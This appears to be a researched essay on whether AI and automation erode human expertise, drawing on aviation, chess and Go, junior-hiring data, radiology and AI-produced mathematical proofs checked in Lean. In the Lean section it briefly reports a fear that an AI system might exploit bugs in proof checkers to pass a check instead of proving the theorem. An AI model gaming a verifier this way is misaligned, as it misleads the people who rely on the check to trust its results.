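Stephen Casner and colleagues tested which flying skills fade by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in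 the route and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks.

Practice may affect hand control too. In *Flying the Needles*, a 2016 study of 126 airline pilots, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann found that long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. Neither team had earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not directly measure how much skill any pilot had lost. Casner's pilots had also learned to fly before spending years with automation, so the results are weak evidence about people who never had that experience.

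In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France flight over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew let the aircraft stall and did not recover from it. Less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

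Yet flying became much safer as automation spread. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety* (2024) that between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight. Between 2018 and 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, a risk about 39 times lower. Automation explains only part of this improvement, because engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and accident investigation also got better.

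Accident rates can fall even if pilots lose their skills. Suppose, for illustration, that without automation there would be 1 accident per million flights. Automation prevents most of these, leaving 0.2, but in 10 flights per million it fails and the crew must take over. If well-practised crews mishandle 1% of these emergencies, they add 0.1 accidents, for a total of 0.3. If crews who lack practice mishandle 4%, the total is 0.6. Flying is then safer than it was without automation, but twice as dangerous as it would be if the crews had kept in practice.

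Automation also eliminated whole jobs. Early long-distance airliners carried a navigator and a flight engineer, but most modern ones need only two pilots. Few airline crews could now find their position from the stars, and passengers are no worse off. Step 4 of the argument, that society still needs the experts, is therefore false for the navigator's skill, though it remains true for the ability to take over when the automation fails.

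### Chess and Go

Machines have outplayed the best people at chess since at least 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, a leading player. People have kept learning both games, and the best evidence suggests that professional Go players have improved. This counts against the view that people stop developing skills once machines surpass them.

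In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades but rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory. Players also tried more new moves, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties.

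Some of this improvement may be imitation. A player who memorises an opening from a program will score well when a similar program judges the moves, even if she does not fully understand them. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, found the largest gains in the early part of the game, where memorisation is most useful, and larger gains among younger players. But a professional who copies an opening still has to play the rest of the game alone against a strong opponent, and it would be hard to benefit from the opening without understanding at least some of the ideas behind it.

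Computers helped chess players train long before they could beat the best players. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, in *Training with AI* (2023), studied the spread of chess computers from the late 1970s, which reached some players earlier than others. Players who could train with them improved, which suggests that a machine can partly replace a human training partner. But playing a computer did not teach people how to exploit the kinds of mistakes that humans make.

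A strong program gives a learner a good opponent at any hour and shows her which moves were mistakes. Tournament rules forbid players to consult a computer, so she has good reason to use the program to learn rather than to do the work for her. Experiments with students likewise found that AI usually helped when the learners did the thinking.

People also play because they enjoy it, and spectators want to watch human competitors. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But not everyone finds playing worthwhile once a machine is better. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and gave AI's superiority as a reason.

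Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose a move, is closer to ordinary work because its main international federation allows them to use computers. The great majority of top games now end in a draw, since both players can check their moves with programs stronger than any human. Skill at choosing which lines to investigate still helps a little, but a better player has much less chance of winning.

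Employers usually want the work done and do not care whether a person did it unaided. A customer will not pay extra for a bridge whose loads a young engineer calculated without a computer. Chess and Go are therefore good evidence that machines can teach advanced skills, but not that companies will keep paying beginners to learn them.

### What kept people practising

The fields differ in how much reason they give people to practise skills that a machine could make unnecessary.

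| Field | Main reason to practise | What happened to human skill |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic surgery | The trainee's own ambition | Only a minority became competent |
| Colonoscopy | Some examinations took place without AI | Fell in Poland, no clear fall in Norway or Japan |
| Accounting | Little while the software worked | Staff could not do routine tasks |
| Aviation | Legal requirements | Hand control mostly survived, but some thinking skills weakened |
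| Chess and Go | Enjoyment and competition | Go professionals improved |

Airline pilots have to pass regular simulator checks and make a minimum number of recent take-offs and landings. Every airline must pay for this practice, so none can save money by dropping it. This solves the problem Garicano describes, in which every firm would like somebody else to train its experts. Regulators can also change the requirements after an accident. The United States, for example, now requires airline pilots to practise full-stall recovery in a simulator.

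A licence protects only the skills that its examiners test. Surgeons also need licences, but most residents in Beane's study could complete their training without becoming good at robotic surgery. Requiring them to attend a certain number of operations would not have helped much if they spent nearly all of each one watching. A better rule would count the time they spent at the controls or test what they could do there.

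Simulators work well when they reproduce the task accurately and trainees have time to use them. Airlines schedule simulator sessions as part of a pilot's job. But Beane found that surgical residents often had to wait for an empty operating room, because the simulator ran on the robot's own console, and many had no time to stay late. Beane recommends that trainees struggle with real cases, since simulators leave out many of the things that go wrong.

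Airline hiring suggests, though, that structured training can replace a good deal of entry-level work when people know exactly which skills a job requires. American airlines usually require 1,500 flying hours, which many new pilots build up by teaching in small aircraft. European airlines can hire copilots with only a few hundred hours and extensive simulator training, and they have a comparable safety record.

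As machines improve, practising without them adds proportionally more time to the work. If a team has 100 tasks that each take one hour with AI and two without, doing five unaided raises the total from 100 hours to 105. If a better AI can do in one hour what takes a person ten, doing five of 100 such tasks unaided raises the total to 145 hours. A firm under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to stop the unaided work. Bainbridge's point about successful automation therefore has an economic side, since practice becomes hardest to justify when staff get the least of it from their ordinary work.

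Some technical professions already have protections like those in aviation. Operators at American nuclear power stations, for instance, must pass an operating test every year. Most programmers need no licence, and their employers rarely test what they can do without AI, so their situation is closer to the accountants'. A software company could copy the Polish clinics by measuring programmers' performance with and without AI, which would at least reveal a loss of skill before the tools failed.

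These fields may give too favourable a picture, because all of them still needed or wanted people. Researchers can test pilots' manual flying because airlines still employ pilots, but they would struggle to find enough working telephone-exchange operators for a similar study. Complete automation usually leaves no one doing the work, and whether that is a loss depends on whether anyone will need people with those skills again.

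## Employment and enrolment data on whether fewer people are entering skilled work

If step 2 of the argument is right and automation is taking beginners' work away, employers should need fewer beginners. Employment records can show whether firms are hiring fewer young people, but it is harder to establish that AI is the reason.

### American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. It follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far a language model could help with or take over their tasks. Software developers and receptionists rank high, while construction workers rank low.

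Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups, which is the study's headline figure. For every 1,000 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 890 at the end instead of 1,100. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

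The 19% figure compares young people's employment in exposed and unexposed jobs, so each person who moves from one kind to the other changes both sides of the comparison. It is therefore not the share of young people's jobs that disappeared. Suppose there are 1,000 young people in each kind of job, and 100 move from exposed to unexposed jobs. That leaves 900 and 1,100, a gap of 18%, although only 10% of the exposed group moved and nobody is out of work. Total employment of this age group at the ADP firms fell by only about 2%. The 11% fall is more useful for judging the supply of future experts.

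Even that figure covers far more than advanced technical work. A fall in the number of young bank tellers, for example, doesn't mean that fewer people are training as engineers. The pattern also hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, so it isn't specific to programming.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. This fits step 2, but also any other cause of a hiring freeze, since a freeze always affects newcomers most. Better evidence comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but showed no such pattern where users mostly had it help them do the tasks themselves. The link with automation weakened with workers' age, as expected under step 2. *No Widespread Displacement, but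 the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the results, says that the data alone cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused.

The gap also shrinks after adjusting for education. In a set of firms with records going back to 2018, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved this to 9 points. The smaller figure would be the better estimate of AI's effect if graduates were struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but it would be too low if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what colleges teach.

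The ADP firms are larger than average and may be atypical in other ways. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points at these firms but only about 2 points in a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources showed similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differed mainly in education, health care and public administration. The evidence that entry-level jobs are shrinking is therefore much stronger for office work than for the whole economy.

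### Firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, examined whether the firms that hire fewer juniors are the ones using AI, which comparisons between occupations do not show. They used online CVs from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up under 4% of the firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

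From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters as at other firms. Junior employment at adopters then fell by about 9% relative to other firms over six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. Adopters again cut hiring rather than dismissing people.

The study also found that, after 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs. It found no measurable shift of harder tasks to juniors. Proposals such as frontier apprenticeship depend on firms giving juniors harder work earlier, and these advertisements give little sign that firms were doing so.

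Junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, before firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If they overestimated AI, hiring could recover. But AI has improved so quickly since then that it may still take over those jobs, only later than managers expected.

A comparison between firms can also exaggerate the total loss. If an adopter turns away nine juniors and another firm hires them, a gap appears between the two firms even though total employment is unchanged. Those nine might still learn less, since in Ide's model it matters whom a novice works for. The study also understates the loss in one way, because it counts firms as non-adopters if their staff use AI without a formal plan.

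### France, Canada and recent graduates

*Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the drop as 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment had not changed noticeably more at firms that reported heavy use of AI than at other firms.

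Slower turnover can reduce the number of people who get trained even if no job disappears. If a firm has 100 junior posts and people stay in them for two years, 50 people a year pass through. If they stay for two and a half years, only 40 do. Each person gets more practice, though, so the supply of experts could rise or fall.

A Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little sign that AI was responsible for weak youth hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a broader cause, though AI could also have reduced hiring in some occupations.

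*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) also found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates from June to August 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed did not change the result. These findings are less reassuring about training than about unemployment, because a computer science graduate who manages a shop has a job but is no longer on the way to becoming a senior engineer.

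### Interest rates, overhiring, remote work and offshoring

Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the Stanford team's diagnosis is flawed and propose rising interest rates as a rival explanation. American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. When borrowing is expensive, firms put off spending that takes years to pay back, such as training junior staff.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by allowing for how strongly each occupation usually responds to interest rates. The adjustment left the gap at 18 points, and the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss an effect on software firms or consultancies.

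Overhiring during the pandemic explains part of the fall. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, had risen about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, which ended by late 2022, only reversed the boom, so overhiring does not explain the other 17.

Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming fell over two years in both France and the United States while the value the industry produced kept rising. Falling demand for software is therefore an unlikely cause. The pattern is consistent with AI doing some of the work, but also with firms cutting staff they did not need.

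Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause. Juniors who work from home get less informal help and are harder to supervise, so they are worth less to employers. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports new research finding that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. The effects of remote work and AI are difficult to separate because both affect many of the same jobs. *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) makes this point about France, where junior hiring in office jobs has fallen by 28%.

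Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using job advertisements and online professional profiles, found that the link between AI and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll records, and the link remained. They also found that young people's employment grew more slowly in AI-exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller. But Fairlie and Wu found some connection between graduates' unemployment in 2026 and remote work. The disagreement is unresolved and probably comes from the different data sources.

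The result for jobs that people cannot do from home is also evidence against offshoring as the whole explanation, because those jobs are hard to move abroad. If a company moves its junior programming from Ohio to Bangalore, Indian beginners get the practice that American beginners would have had. America might then depend more on foreign experts, but the world would still have as many experts as before.

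Companies' own statements are not conclusive evidence that AI is causing job losses. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, notes that some firms blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in American office jobs exposed to it, because no other explanation accounts for both the decline's link with automating uses of AI and its continuation after 2022. However, AI's share of the decline could be anywhere from modest to large.

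For step 3, how long the fall lasts matters more than its cause. A profession that stops training people because everybody works from home will run short of experts just as surely as one that gives the work to machines. A fall caused by high interest rates should end when rates come down.

### Fewer computer science students

The number of people entering skilled work can also fall because fewer people study for it. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from American colleges, reported in October 2026 that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science had fallen by more than 12% in one year and by 18% over two. Graduate enrolment in the subject had fallen by 27%. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students were avoiding this subject in particular.

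Press reports link the fall in computing enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. That is plausible for undergraduates, but American graduate programmes in computing recruit heavily from abroad, and tighter visa rules could explain much of the fall there. Some students may also have switched to related subjects, such as data science or electrical engineering, and still intend to work in software.

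Fewer computing students does not necessarily mean fewer good engineers. If the students lost were drawn mainly by the salary, the most committed may remain. But students decide at 18, before most of them can know how good they would become, so some future experts have probably chosen other fields.

### Whether higher pay ends a shortage

Many economists would expect a shortage of engineers to correct itself, because employers would offer higher salaries and more students would then choose engineering. Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) examines how this works when training takes years. Students in the model respond to current salaries but graduate four years later, along with everyone else who responded to the same salaries, so enrolment and pay overshoot in turn. These swings trace a cobweb shape on a graph of supply and demand,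 which gives the model its name.

Suppose 10,000 engineers normally graduate each year and start on $80,000. Each additional 1,000 graduates reduce the starting salary by $4,000, and every $1,000 change in salary adds or removes 200 new students a year. A slump then cuts the starting salary to $60,000 for four years before demand returns to normal.

| Years | Graduates a year | Starting salary | New students a year |
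|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 10,000 | $60,000 | 6,000 |
| 4–7 | 6,000 | $96,000 | 13,200 |
| 8–11 | 13,200 | $67,200 | 7,400 |
| 12–15 | 7,400 | $90,200 | 12,000 |

The shortage of graduates begins in year 4, when the slump is already over. The high salaries of years 4 to 7 then produce a glut. Each swing is 80% as large as the previous one, so the market gradually settles. If students responded more strongly, with more than 250 joining or leaving for every $1,000, the swings would grow instead.

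Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen found in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004) that enrolment responds to career prospects and that students partly anticipate future demand. A student who expects others to stay away has a good reason to enrol, so enrolment overshoots less than it would if students considered only current conditions.

Computer science degrees have fallen and recovered before. After the dot-com crash, the number of bachelor's degrees American colleges awarded in the subject fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to 38,000 in 2009, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. By 2021 it had passed 100,000. The earlier fall was about twice as large, in percentage terms, as the current two-year drop in undergraduate enrolment, yet the software industry kept growing, partly by hiring foreign engineers and people with other degrees.

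That recovery depended on companies wanting to hire graduates. Freeman's model counts everyone who finishes the degree as an engineer, but the five-step argument is about graduates who can't get the job where they would learn the rest. High salaries for senior engineers won't help these graduates unless some employer is willing to train them, and Garicano explains why each employer would rather leave the training to others. A shortage of experts would also take longer to correct, because experts take much longer to train than graduates and the shortage can go unnoticed for years.

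Pay currently gives students little information about job prospects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed young workers, so firms have adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than paying them less. Students can still learn from older friends that jobs are scarce, but little about whether the scarcity will last until they graduate.

### Radiology

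In 2016, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. In a survey of Canadian medical students that Gong and colleagues published in 2019, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that anxiety about AI had changed their minds.

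Demand for radiologists has risen despite the arrival of AI tools that read scans. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Many AI tools could spot a particular disease on a particular kind of scan, but radiologists spend much of their time on other work, such as advising colleagues and talking to patients. Hospitals also order more scans when reading them becomes quicker.

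An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had taken Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, they would have begun to run short of new ones in about 2021, while demand was still growing. This supports the case for training some people as insurance.

Radiology is weaker evidence that the market will protect junior programmers. The law generally requires a doctor to take responsibility for reading a scan, and the American government pays hospitals much of the cost of training residents. Software companies have no such obligation or subsidy. AI in 2016 could classify images, but today's systems can complete whole programming tasks, so employers have far more reason to do without beginners. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

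### What headcounts leave out

The number of top practitioners in 20 years will depend on how many people enter the field, how many stay and how many of those become exceptionally good. Suppose 10,000 people enter each year, half are still there after 20 years, and 2% of those have reached the top. Each year's intake then produces 100 top practitioners. If 11% fewer people enter and nothing else changes, each intake produces 89. If just as many enter but only 1% of those who stay reach the top, because AI has taken the work that used to teach them, each intake produces 50. Employment data would show the fall in entrants but not the fall in the share who reach the top, which causes a much larger loss in this example.

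The fall in entrants might reduce the number of top practitioners by less than 11%, since employers try to keep the most promising applicants. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors from middle-ranking universities suffered the largest falls, while those from the most and least prestigious ones saw smaller falls. This offers some reassurance if future leaders come mainly from famous universities. But recruiters cannot reliably tell which 22-year-olds will be outstanding at 40, so a field that hires fewer people is more likely to miss some of them.

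Promotions are also hard to interpret. At firms that adopted AI, juniors became slightly more likely to be promoted. They might have been learning faster, or they might have faced fewer rivals for each senior post. An employer short of experienced people can also give the title of senior engineer to less skilled people, and the number of senior engineers would then hide the shortage.

Researchers would get better data by following each year's entrants through their careers. They could record which tasks entrants do in their first five years and who reviews their work, and give them the same difficult problems, without AI, at two, five and ten years' experience. Public software projects already record who fixes the hardest bugs, so researchers could check whether newcomers are taking over that work from people who started before 2022. They could make a similar comparison in professions with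 a demanding final exam if the pass mark stayed stable.

The tests would need a baseline from people who trained before AI was widely available. The youngest of them already have several years' experience, so it is too late to test how well they worked without AI at two years. Researchers can still test them at five and ten years, but only if they start soon.

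## Whether skill held by machines counts as skill a society has lost

Testing how young engineers work without AI could show that people were losing a skill, but not that anyone was worse off. If machines did the same work reliably, customers might never notice the loss. Step 4 of the argument is that society would still need human experts, and step 5 is that it would struggle to get them back. Both steps depend on what happens to a skill when it passes from people to machines.

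### Lower layers that people have already given up

People have long handed over the simpler parts of technical work to machines. Early programmers wrote assembly code, in which each instruction stands for one basic processor operation. Most programmers now write in languages closer to English, which programs called compilers translate for the processor. Engineers likewise stopped doing long calculations by hand. Neither change caused a decline, and both freed people to work on harder problems. The economist David Autor (2024) lists typesetting and shoeing horses among the skills that once earned higher pay, and points out that software engineers did not exist until new technology created a need for them.

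Leonard Read, an American campaigner for free markets, argued in the essay *I, Pencil* (1958) that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes loggers, graphite miners, chemists and many others. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) applies the same idea to mathematics. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he relied on results that he trusted but had not worked through himself. Appiah concludes that knowledge has become a matter of finding and combining what others know, and describes AI as a new participant in this network of shared knowledge.

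Until now, every part of the network of skills a society relies on has contained people. Suppose making a pencil takes 30 crafts, each practised by 1,000 people who can make one only by working together. If machines took over one craft and its last human practitioner retired, 29,000 people would still know their own part, yet people alone could no longer make a pencil. A programmer who cannot read assembly code is better placed than those 29,000, because she can ask somebody who writes compilers.

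This reply goes too far if it means that people have always understood what they relied on. Fogbank's makers did not know why their process worked, and companies sold aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. But in both cases there were people able to investigate, and a society loses much more when nobody is left who can.

### Harmful, harmless and useful losses

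Appiah thinks most losses of skill are harmless in the long run. Fluency in Morse code stopped mattering when the telegraph lines disappeared, and few people miss scrubbing laundry by hand. Other losses bring benefits. In the 1970s, Greek men at a Boston bakery studied by the sociologist Richard Sennett judged the bread by eye and nose, burned their arms on the ovens and strained their backs lifting trays. By the 1990s, the staff ran the ovens from a screen. A much wider range of people could do the job, although it paid less and the workers no longer thought of themselves as real bakers.

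Appiah calls a loss "erosive" if relying on a tool weakens basic abilities and people gain nothing in return. Erosive loss can use up a society's reserve skills, which people seldom need but must have when something fails. The US Naval Academy, for example, brought back basic lessons in navigating by the stars in case an enemy jammed satellite signals. Reserve skills only have to exist somewhere, and a few competent sailors might be enough to guide a fleet. Appiah is most troubled by "constitutive" loss, in which people lose capacities they use every day, such as judgement and empathy.

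The Naval Academy neglected star navigation for years before deciding that it was a reserve skill, so these categories are easier to apply in hindsight. Morse code is also a poor comparison for automated engineering, because the telegraph lines disappeared along with the skill of using them. A society that automated the design of its power grid would still have the grid, and could do without the human skill only while the machines worked.

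Appiah expects expertise to move from producing work to judging it, and cites a 2024 study in which programmers with an AI assistant spent less time writing code and more time assessing it. Step 4 would then remain true for as long as people could catch errors that machines missed.

### Machines at the top of the skill hierarchy

AI has begun to do work in mathematics that the best mathematicians had attempted for generations without success. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains the hypothesis as the claim that the distribution of prime numbers never strays too far from an expected pattern. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, and had proved hundreds of other results by assuming it was true.

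Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. The conjecture, which had been open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look almost the same, but the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows far faster as the grid gets larger.

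Mathematicians could once answer this kind of progress with the abstraction objection. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Jordan Ellenberg, who predicted in 2014 that if machines took over much of today's research, people would reclassify it as "computation" and move on to something else. That works as long as there is harder mathematics that people can do and machines cannot, and Aaronson no longer expects there to be much. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), he calls human mathematicians "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth".

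People still write proofs, however. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Williams adds that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. Engineers often have to build something and wait to see whether it fails, and reasoning cannot replace that test.

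If AI can do a field's hardest work, a shortage of human experts need not reduce output or slow progress, which weakens the case for step 4 of the decline argument. But such an AI also leaves people fewer ways to notice that something has gone wrong, which supports the argument.

### Trusting a proof that nobody could have written

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Working out which two numbers multiply to give 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anybody can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code rather than an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language that extends this kind of checking to whole proofs. It spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), points out that users don't have to trust the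 kernel, because they can export a proof and run it through a checker that somebody else has written.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked the Riemann proof in about a day. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the wording to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was Mathlib's version. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

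Two of those checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains why he built one of them. AI had become very good at finding bugs, and during 2026 people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people feared that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had not seen one do this without being asked.

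Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. An obvious way of writing this in Lean is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That version has no valid proof, but an author can also prove a true statement that differs from the one a reader expects.

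In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily be misled. Another company, Axiom, announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

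A checked proof may also teach people very little. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody had yet understood the Riemann proof. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

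People may eventually find a shorter explanation. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that universities now routinely teach undergraduates general relativity and quantum mechanics, which took brilliant people generations to develop. But researchers have less reason to write explanations if a checked proof is enough to earn credit. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), mathematicians were already using Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow.

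Engineers can use the same method on software. A proof could show that a flight-control program never banks an aircraft by more than 25 degrees, but not that 25 is a sensible limit or that the sensors will work. Somebody has to decide what to prove, and for most engineering nobody can write down everything a good design must do. Machine checking therefore changes step 4 more than it refutes it. A society could rely on results that no human could have produced, and might need far fewer experts, but it would still want some who could judge whether those results answered the right question.

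### What mathematicians say about training successors

A doctoral thesis used to be good evidence that its author had become a mathematician. In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Koberda (2026) argues that it no longer is, because a student can get a sophisticated proof from AI without much expertise. Finding a subtle mistake in that proof may still take years of training. Koberda would therefore train students both with and without AI, and judge them on what they understand. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) similarly want universities to rely more on talks, oral exams and mentoring.

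Koberda's main reason for keeping human experts is "epistemic redundancy", meaning people's ability to question and overrule a machine's judgement. This helps only if they overrule it at the right times. Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 engineering decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A human reviewer spots half the errors but also wrongly overrules 1% of the correct decisions. She prevents 50 errors and introduces 999, so the total rises from 100 to 1,049. She would do more good if her objections led to further tests instead of replacing the machine's decisions.

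In *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) debate whether anybody would train mathematicians if AI alone could solve every problem that people and AI could solve together. Koberda fears that universities would close their mathematics departments and that the culture of doing mathematics might then be impossible to revive. Kontorovich accepts that this could happen if every university closed its department at once, but he expects some to hold out, do better than the rest and persuade others to copy them.

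Koberda answers that this could take decades, long enough to break the succession of teachers. The earlier arithmetic on delayed shortages supports him, since a university that closed its department would notice little harm until the closure was expensive to reverse.

Kontorovich also assumes that most people who want to learn deep mathematics will want human teachers. His main evidence is how much children disliked remote lessons during the pandemic. Koberda is less sure, because a future AI might be better company than a human tutor.

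In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student explains why they will quit academic research after graduating. The student feels that the profession is turning into something "I did not sign up for", and says neither job security nor AI's superior ability is the reason. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, in Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to "Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?"* (2026), says many students think the same way. If so, higher salaries might not bring back those who leave.

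Mathematicians have an interest in preserving their profession, and some of their arguments would not persuade an outsider. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) rejects the view that mathematics can flourish as long as something keeps producing mathematical truth, on the grounds that mathematics is by definition a human practice. That definition does not show that losing the practice would harm anyone outside the profession. Litt (2026) makes a testable claim in *A beginning for mathematics*. He thinks that unless universities adapt, human understanding of mathematics could stall even if AI were superhuman at it, and that mathematical progress might stall too.

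### Output without independence

Suppose a country's machines design, run and repair its power grid and factories better than people ever did, and no one there can do the work. Whether the country has declined then depends on which of the four measures of decline one uses.

| Measure | While the machines work | If they stop for good |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Probably higher than before | Falls sharply |
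| Maintaining and rebuilding | Machines can do it, people cannot | Nobody can do it |
| Progress | Possibly faster | Stops |
| Human control | Depends on whether people can still direct and check the machines | People are in charge but can do little |

This country can still make everything it used to, unlike post-Roman Britain, which lost the potter's wheel. It is more like a country that depends on a foreign ally's engineers, as Britain partly did when Electric Boat helped with its submarines. The skill is available as long as the machines keep working and do what people ask, and their owners allow access to them. An economist interested only in output would see no decline, but someone who cares about independence could reasonably say that a serious one had already happened.

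### Dependence and human control

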